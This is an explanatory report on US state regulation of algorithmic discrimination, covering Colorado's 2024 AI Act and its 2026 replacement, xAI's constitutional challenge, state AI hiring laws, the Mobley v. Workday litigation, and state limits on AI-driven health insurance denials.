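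The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of any of 12 listed traits, including race, sex, age, disability and limited English, or another legally protected trait. The definition covered disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. But because of the word "unlawful", a gap between groups did not count if the company could justify it under existing discrimination law. The law also made exceptions for a company testing its own system for bias, or using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

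Developers, which build or substantially modify these systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, a company would not violate the law merely because its system discriminated. The attorney general would have to show that it had failed to take sensible precautions. A company that carried out the law's specific duties could start with a presumption in its favor. For a deployer, the main duties were:

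- run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as NIST's framework for AI risks;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system;
- notify people before using the system to decide about them;
- after an adverse decision, disclose the main reasons, how much the system contributed, and what kinds of data it processed and from which sources;
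- let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated.

Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had used for training, what the system's known limits were, and how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed that risk. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and impact assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions.

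Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Victims could not sue under it, but they could still sue under older discrimination laws. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through testing, internal review or user feedback and otherwise followed a recognized risk standard.

### How an impact assessment differs from a bias audit

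Under the Colorado law, a company could write its own impact assessment, whereas a New York City audit must be done by an independent auditor. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, known risks of discrimination, safeguards and monitoring, along with "any metrics" the company used to evaluate performance. The statute did not say which metrics to use or require the company to compare selection rates.

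Colorado's assessment was broader than New York's audit, which covers only sex, race and ethnicity in hiring and promotion. The attorney general could demand a copy of the assessment, but the state's open records law did not cover it, so outsiders could not have recalculated its figures as researchers did with New York's published audits.

A Colorado employer whose hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.25 for women could have kept the ratio private, but it would have had to investigate the gap and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk of unlawful discrimination. The weakness of this approach was that only one office could check whether a company had done this honestly.

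### The delay

The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis had signed it with "reservations", warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and competition. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists later doubts among Colorado officials. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats, including U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the law "really problematic".

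The legislature met in a special session the same month and moved the date to June 30, 2026, without changing the law's requirements. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), a working group convened by Polis published a proposed amendment on March 17, 2026, but three weeks later nobody had introduced it as a bill.

### xAI's claims

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. In its complaint, xAI cites the officials' doubts as evidence against the law, but the remarks it quotes are about costs and competition, not whether the law is constitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups the claims into four theories: free speech, the Commerce Clause, vagueness and equal protection.

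Colorado has not answered any of them in court because the judge suspended the June 12 deadline for its reply. Mekelburg reported in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that the attorney general's office declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the case. The replies below therefore come from the statute and earlier cases.

xAI's main argument is about compelled speech. It says that Grok, its chatbot, expresses ideas, and that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change Grok's answers to match Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. This overstates what the law covered. A developer's duty concerned discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and only in consequential decisions. A conversation with Grok about racial justice is not a decision about anyone's job or loan.

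xAI says the law covered Grok because recruiters can use it to screen resumes and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. But when an employer relies on a ranking to reject people, the ranking looks more like part of a hiring decision than like an opinion. If the First Amendment protected it fully, ordinary job discrimination law would be in trouble too.

xAI has a better argument against the disclosure duties. A public statement on how a developer manages the risk of discrimination goes beyond plain facts about a product, so a court might well apply a stricter test than *Zauderer*. The 2024 law did contain a clause cancelling any obligation that infringed free speech rights, but this would not have helped much, because a company could not know in advance which obligations a court would cancel.

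xAI claims that Colorado violated the Commerce Clause by regulating the whole country, since the law protected Colorado residents wherever a company built or used the AI. But the law applied only to companies doing business in Colorado, and xAI's complaint acknowledges that it has customers there, though it has no office in the state. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law, a burden on out-of-state companies is rarely enough to win a Commerce Clause claim.

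xAI also called three of the law's terms too vague. The statute defined two of them, "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", at length. It did not define the third, "historical discrimination".

### The equal protection argument

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It followed President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge such laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important to the public.

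The Justice Department challenged both the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and the exception for diversity. Against the duty, it argued that automated systems will inevitably produce some differences between groups, and that a company that fears penalties will adjust its system until those differences disappear, without waiting for a court to decide whether they were unlawful. In the department's words, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The company would then be treating people differently because of race or sex. The department argued that a state may not do this itself without a very strong justification, and so may not pressure companies into doing it.

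The concern has some support in Supreme Court cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters who lost their chance at promotion. It relied on Title VII, but Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection.

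There are good replies to the department's argument. Comparing results by race does not treat any applicant differently, and a company can often reduce a gap without adjusting anyone's score by race, for example by removing a factor that has nothing to do with the job. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims while encouraging race-neutral remedies and warning against quotas, and Colorado's law set no numerical target. A judge who accepted the department's argument in full would probably also cast doubt on Title VII's ban on unjustified disparate impact, which dates from a 1971 Supreme Court ruling and applies far beyond AI.

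The exception for diversity was easier to attack. It covered only the use of a system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, although xAI's summary makes it sound as if Colorado had approved any discrimination intended to increase diversity. An employer could rely on it to advertise a job more widely, but not to choose whom to hire. Still, an employer that showed a job ad only to one racial group might have claimed the exception, and Colorado would have had trouble defending that.

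### The pause in enforcement

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, all three parties asked the court to pause it. They said legislators might replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27.

His order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. xAI must file its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Unlike the recent injunctions against election deepfake laws, the order is not limited to the company that sued, so it seems to protect every developer and deployer in Colorado.

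No judge has ruled on whether either law is constitutional. The docket, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows no answer from Colorado and no request for an injunction. The only entries after April concern a lawyer's withdrawal.

Polis signed the replacement on May 14, but it does not repeal the old provisions until January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties seem to have formally taken effect on June 30, 2026, for six months. Weiser confirmed that his office would not enforce them over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The court order would have prevented enforcement anyway.

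### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored this one, and it passed with broad bipartisan support, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

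The law applies if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical uses do not count. This test is slightly narrower than the 2024 test, which required only that the output could have changed the outcome. It is much broader than New York City's, because the output need not outweigh every other criterion.

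The replacement law covers education, employment, residential real estate in Colorado, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It no longer covers legal services. Many insurers and health care providers follow separate rules. The law excludes advertising, search and content moderation, as well as tools that only summarize information for a human reviewer without scoring or ranking people.

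Developers must tell deployers what the product is for, how it should not be used, what categories of data they trained it on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it and review its results. They must also give notice of important updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the product for such decisions. This limit addresses part of xAI's complaint, since a company that sells a general chatbot and does not market it for hiring has far fewer obligations if a recruiter uses it that way.

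A deployer must notify people before it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can ask for more detail, correct inaccurate data and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the original evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

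The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity. It also dropped impact assessments, yearly reviews, risk management programs, public statements about risk, and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining provisions concern whether people know about a decision and can challenge it, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a focus on transparency and consumer rights. The new law is wider than the old one in one respect because it has no general exemption for small deployers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out in *A view from DC*.

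If software leads to illegal discrimination, the new law also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer under existing discrimination law. A contract that makes one of them cover damages for the other's discriminatory acts is generally void, so a vendor generally can't use its standard terms to make employers pay for bias that the vendor caused. These rules may change how companies build hiring software more than the notices will, but only if applicants sue.

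The attorney general still has sole power to enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can go to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of the new work, assuming it would need less than half an extra staff position.

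### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose Dana, a 58-year-old accountant in Denver, applies for a job at a company with 200 employees. The company's software scores 300 applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. Dana scores 41, largely because the software recorded that her last job ended in 2014 instead of 2024.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice of the software's purpose and the kind of decision | Notice that the company uses such software, which can be a posted link |
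| After the rejection | The main reasons, how much the software contributed, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; more detail on request |
| Wrong date | Chance to correct it | Chance to correct it, but not the score itself |
| Human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Company's duty to check for bias | Yearly assessment and reasonable care | None under this law |

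The 2024 law would have given Dana a more useful explanation. If the company had told her that it rejected her mainly for a long gap in her work history, she would have known at once that something was wrong. The new law does not expressly require the company to give its reasons. Dana would learn that a score decided who got an interview, but she would have to request her data to find the mistake.

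The new law is clearer about the review. Someone with authority would have to look at Dana's resume instead of just confirming the 41. But the company could argue that it can't reasonably reconsider 280 people, and neither law entitles her to an interview or requires the company to keep the job open.

Suppose the software also gives low scores to most applicants over 50. Under the 2024 law, the company's yearly assessment should have considered age, and the company would have had to tell the attorney general if it had discovered unlawful discrimination. Dana would not have seen the assessment. Under the new law, nobody has to look for the pattern, but Dana can request the name of the software and its developer, which would help her lawyer bring an age discrimination case. Neither law would have given her a published ratio. The old law was better at uncovering discrimination that no single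 applicant could notice, provided that companies did the assessments, while the new law depends on applicants who ask questions and can afford to sue.

### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes the process, which also covers a new state law on chatbots. Weiser proposed rules on August 11, issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, the August draft extended duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain and set detailed standards for material influence, explanations and human review. It would require employers to explain how AI influenced a rejection and give detailed information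 about the data sources, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. That could restore some of what Dana lost when the legislature removed the duty to give reasons.

Business groups disliked the old law and are wary of the new rules. NetChoice, a technology trade group, applauded xAI's lawsuit and called the 2024 law state overreach. In July the Computer & Communications Industry Association supported the legislature's goals in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026). At the October hearing, technology, banking and other groups objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the short time before the rules apply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

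The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave the most detailed criticism in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which welcomed some of the October revisions but asked for at least 12 months to comply. Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber replied that this promise does not bind future decisions. Its concern is reasonable, especially since Weiser's second and final term ends in January 2027. The Chamber also wants a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. The statute expressly allows the attorney general to create such a presumption, so the Chamber can object only to its breadth.

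In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay applauded, in their joint comments *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the attorney general's use of the rulemaking power. In October the three groups urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. The rules matter because the legislature left them to determine how much a rejected applicant will learn.

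The final rules will also start the 28-day period for xAI's request for an injunction. If the state adopts them at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the attorney general will have to wait until 14 days after a ruling to enforce the law. The new duties apply from January 1, 2027, but unless the parties change their agreement, a company that ignores them in the first weeks of the year will face no penalty from the state. xAI will have to rewrite much of its case, because the legislature has removed the definition, the exception and the duty of care that it challenged.

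## 2024 to 2026: Illinois, California and other states regulate AI in hiring

Illinois wrote the first state law on AI in hiring, which took effect in January 2020 and covers recorded video interviews. An employer that wants software to analyze an applicant's video must say so beforehand, explain in general terms how the software works and what it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. Since 2022, employers that rely only on such software to choose people for in-person interviews have also had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state every year. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2020 requires employers to get a signed waiver before they use a facial recognition service to make a template of an applicant's face during an interview. Consent is weak protection for people who fear that refusing will cost them the job, and neither law sets a penalty.

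Since 2024, states have mostly applied discrimination law to hiring software, whether or not the applicant agreed to its use. They differ mainly in what a rejected applicant has to prove.

### Illinois looks at the effect

House Bill 3773 originally would have limited predictive analytics by barring employers from using an applicant's zip code as a stand-in for race, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, covers every protected class and nearly every kind of AI. It became law in August 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

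Under the act, an employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of a job. This covers disparate impact. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Because many American cities are segregated, software can use addresses to sort people by race without recording their race.

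Employers must give notice when they use AI for any of these purposes. Unlike New York City's law, the Illinois act applies no matter how much weight the employer gives the software's output, so a recruiter who has a chatbot rank resumes would probably have to give notice. The act covers anyone who employs at least one person in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

The act requires notice to "an employee", which it defines to include people who work for pay, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants. An employer could argue that it need not notify job applicants, but a court would probably disagree, since the same provision expressly covers recruitment and hiring. The legislature told the state's Department of Human Rights to write rules on when and how to give notice. A draft the department circulated in late 2025 would have required notices in job postings,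 naming the product, its vendor and the decisions it influences. The duty to give notice applied from January 2026, whether or not the rules were final.

### How testing counts in California

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's main job discrimination law, issued regulations on "automated-decision systems" that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover software that makes job decisions or helps people make them. Under the main duties Orrick lists, employers may not use systems that discriminate and must keep the systems' data for at least four years. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer, including through software, as the employer's agent.

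The regulations do not require bias testing, but they make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence for both the applicant's claim and the employer's defense. A court may consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, their results and how the employer responded.

Bias testing is not a safe harbor, and an employer facing a disparate impact claim still has to show that its tool is job-related and necessary. Good testing can support that defense by showing that the employer looked for a less discriminatory option. Finding and correcting a gap between groups also helps against a claim of intentional bias, because it suggests the employer did not want the gap. But testing can hurt an employer that found a serious gap and kept using the tool anyway.

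In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work, objecting that it would have required notice even for innocuous tools. Its successor, SB 947, takes effect in July 2027 and mainly covers current employees. Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. In hiring, the law mostly repeats that employers may not use software to break civil rights laws, though it also forbids them to infer a person's protected status. Two more California laws take effect in January 2027, according to Orrick. One bans AI workplace surveillance that infers employees' emotions, with some exceptions, and the other requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when automation is a substantial cause.

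California's privacy rules will give applicants more protection. From January 1, 2027, covered businesses must assess the risks of automated hiring decisions, notify people beforehand and explain the logic on request. People can also opt out, with exceptions for some hiring tools.

### New Jersey, Texas and Connecticut

In December 2025 New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out how disparate impact works under the state's discrimination law, and their examples include automated hiring tools. The steps are much the same as under Title VII, though the employer must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest.

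Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, is narrower. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, it bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims and is the strictest such provision in any state. "Strictest" seems overstated, because California has barred defendants since January 2026 from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and employers were already responsible for the selection methods they chose. As Mills describes it, the Connecticut rule stops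 employers from blaming the software, but it might not stop them from arguing that the software measures something the job requires.

### Does any state require a bias audit?

As of December 2026, New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test hiring tools for bias, but no state does. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, called only for companies to assess their own systems. California will open a public registry of AI auditors in 2029 and bar unregistered firms from performing audits that state law requires. No California law requires an audit of hiring software, so the registry will not by itself lead to such audits.

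### The same tool in three states

The tool in the earlier example of a New York City audit selected 120 of 400 men and 42 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Suppose the employer never meant to disadvantage women.

| | Illinois | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap support a claim? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself under the 2026 AI law; yes under older job discrimination law |
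| Does earlier testing matter? | The act does not mention it | Yes, for or against the employer | Under the AI law, a company that finds its own violation through testing has a defense |
| Who can act? | The applicant and the state | The applicant and the state | Only the attorney general under the AI law; the applicant under the older law |

In Illinois the applicant would file a charge with the Department of Human Rights and could later go to court. The 2026 amendment does not expressly let an employer justify the gap. But Illinois courts usually look to federal law when they interpret the state's act, so an employer could probably argue that the tool is job-related.

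A California applicant could ask what the employer did about the 0.70 result. If the employer found the gap in March, learned that the tool was penalizing career breaks, removed that factor and tested again, it would be in a much better position than if it had done nothing about the report. An employer that never tested would have to explain why.

A Texas employer that knew about the gap and kept using the tool did not necessarily intend the gap. In a 1979 case on veterans' preferences in public jobs, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. But the Texas Labor Code has long recognized disparate impact claims, and so does Title VII. The 2026 law therefore limits what the attorney general can do about the tool, but a woman the tool rejected can still bring the same claims as before.

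### The federal retreat

Those federal claims have lost most of their government support. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had by then deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software. That September, the agency told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. It later voted to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

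An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of an agency that could investigate for free and demand an employer's records before anyone filed a lawsuit. That help matters a good deal when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

The loss is limited in that the EEOC had never sued an employer over AI even before the order, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) by Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers. The EEOC's settlement with iTutorGroup concerned software programmed to reject applicants above a fixed age, which is deliberate discrimination and can be challenged without a disparate impact theory.

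State agencies can still investigate these cases under their own laws, which cover smaller employers than Title VII does. Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees, California's law to those with at least five, and the Illinois act to those with at least one.

State law matters most for age discrimination. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, so a 58-year-old applicant rejected by a scoring tool there has no federal age discrimination claim without proof of intent. Illinois House Bill 3773 covers age and prohibits discriminatory effects regardless of intent.

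### Mobley v. Workday

A major lawsuit over hiring software relies mainly on older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which makes human resources software, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have signaled his race, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

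Mobley first had to show that discrimination law covers a software vendor, since Workday never decided whether to hire him. According to Seyfarth, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected his theory in July 2024 that Workday was an employment agency, but let him argue that it acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, employers had handed part of their traditional role to software that recommended some applicants and rejected others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

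In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join a nationwide age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the group could proceed together for the time being because all the applicants' claims raised the same central question, whether the system put older people at a disadvantage. This was so even though employers used the software differently and the applicants' qualifications varied. Workday warned that the group might number hundreds of millions. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

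In January 2026 Workday argued that federal law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims based on age. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Workday relied on the two contrary appeals courts and on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. Lin let the claims go forward in March, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The Ninth Circuit may still reverse her at the end of the case.

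If it does, California law could save part of the age claim. The plaintiffs, by then four, had added claims under the state's discrimination law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let those claims proceed for applicants who live outside California, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. Workday could also be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also allowed a claim that the software may treat medical leave or patterns of treatment as signs of disability. These rulings decided which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether Workday discriminated.

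On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Its arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out, are mostly about proof:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, Workday says, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.
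- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data had none, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the features as from 112 that had.

The causation argument is the most dangerous for the plaintiffs, because disparate impact law requires them to link the gap to a particular practice. The comparison of employers is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail at any employer. Rejections at both sets of employers therefore do not show that rejection rates were equal, or that older and younger applicants fared alike.

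The plaintiffs can't show bias from their own rejections either. They cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independent of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. The real share is surely higher, since people differ in qualifications and apply for different jobs. Mobley's rejections are a good reason to examine the software, but only results for whole groups can show bias.

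Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, each applicant will have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts.

In 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black job seeker in Michigan, sued an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, over screening software that he says rejected him for about 150 jobs. In January 2026 two applicants sued the vendor Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like credit checks, which would give applicants a right to see and dispute them. Eightfold says that it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide. Unlike Mobley, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that the scores were biased, which is the hardest part of his case.

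### Cost, accuracy and proof

Small employers have the strongest complaint about cost. Ogletree Deakins notes that the Illinois law has no specific exemptions. A shop that hires three people a year cannot produce a meaningful impact ratio from its own applicants. Workers' advocates reply that the vendor has data from many customers and can test the tool once for all of them. This works if the vendor shares the results and the shop uses the tool in the ordinary way, but not if each customer configures it differently, as Workday says its customers do.

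Workday told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications, that customers control their hiring, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing staff and so may favor applicants who resemble them. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025), by a consultancy with an interest in such work, argues that assurances of neutrality are not enough. It proposes changing a candidate's race or gender in past applications and checking whether the recommendation changes. That test would catch software that reacts to the trait itself, but it could miss software that penalizes career gaps, because changing "woman" to "man" doesn't remove the gap. An employer would therefore need the impact ratio as well.

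Employers also argue that strict rules will push them back to human screeners, whose biases nobody measures. But biased software could affect more applicants than a biased recruiter at one company, since more than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software.

The applicants' main difficulty is proof, and bias testing has not yet helped them much. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected it because the company's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company generally can't keep such data secret and also use it as evidence. An employer in California will therefore have to choose between keeping its tests privileged, which gives up the credit that the state's regulations offer for them, and disclosing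 them, which gives applicants the first thing they have to prove if the tests show a ratio of 0.70.

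## 2021 to 2026: automated decisions in health care, insurance, lending and housing

Outside hiring, states have mostly regulated automated decisions one field at a time, with Colorado's general law as the main exception. They have banned some uses of software, required that a human make certain decisions, and required companies to test their tools, notify people and let them opt out. States have passed the most legislation on health insurance, partly because of lawsuits over denied care.

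### The lawsuits over denied care

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating a patient. In a 2025 survey by insurance regulators, 68% of companies selling individual major medical coverage used or were exploring AI to approve these requests, and 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

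In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving the hospital. They allege the company used it to override doctors in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, while knowing it had a 90% error rate. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims proceed and excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process first. UnitedHealth says the program guides its staff and does not decide coverage. Humana faces a similar suit over the same program.

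The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that patients win, and the complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. For every 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and no information on whether the other 99,800 were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate is probably lower than 90%. A high reversal rate also doesn't show that software caused the errors. The health research group KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 82% of the prior authorization denials that patients appealed in 2023, whether or not AI was involved.

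ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors rejected the mismatches in batches. Cigna said the process simply matches codes to speed up payment for routine tests. Patients in California sued over how little attention the doctors gave each claim, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed.

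### Laws that require a human decision

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying health care services on grounds of medical necessity (State of California, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. When an insurer sends a doctor a denial, it must name the person responsible and give a direct phone number.

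California's law on AI in health insurance bars software from issuing the denials it covers, though an insurer can still have software recommend a denial to the professional who signs it. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) described a less strict rule, a ban on denials based solely on AI.

Four more states passed laws in 2025, which the American Medical Association also lists:

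| State | Limit on software | Other main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None; the law does not mention AI | A medical director must review each medical necessity denial individually, using independent judgment |
| Maryland | It must take account of the patient's own clinical information | Insurers must report every quarter whether they used AI in denials |
| Nebraska | It may not be the sole basis for denying care | Insurers must disclose that they use AI |
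| Texas | It may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The notice must give the clinical basis and the source of the criteria |

Legislators in Texas and Arizona considered stricter wording than they passed. An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers from using software even to suggest a denial. The final act dropped that phrase from the ban, so an insurer can argue that software may lawfully suggest denials. A patient could reply that a program has "partly" made any denial that a reviewer copies from it. The version in the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned AI denials outright. According to the official summary in the House's *HB 2175* (2025), the signed law only forbids relying solely on someone else's recommendation, and it took effect in July 2026.

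At least nine states passed further laws in 2026, according to the lists in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Most of these laws allow software to help with a decision but not to be the sole basis for denying care. Indiana and Illinois also restrict automated downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. Washington insurers must report how many requests they deny with the help of AI, and Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials.

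These laws do not cover everyone. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, keeps states from regulating the self-funded health plans that many large employers offer. Federal rules also generally displace state ones in Medicare Advantage, so the UnitedHealth patients could not have relied on a law like California's. However, a federal rule in force since January 2024 requires a health professional to review medical necessity denials in Medicare Advantage.

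### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

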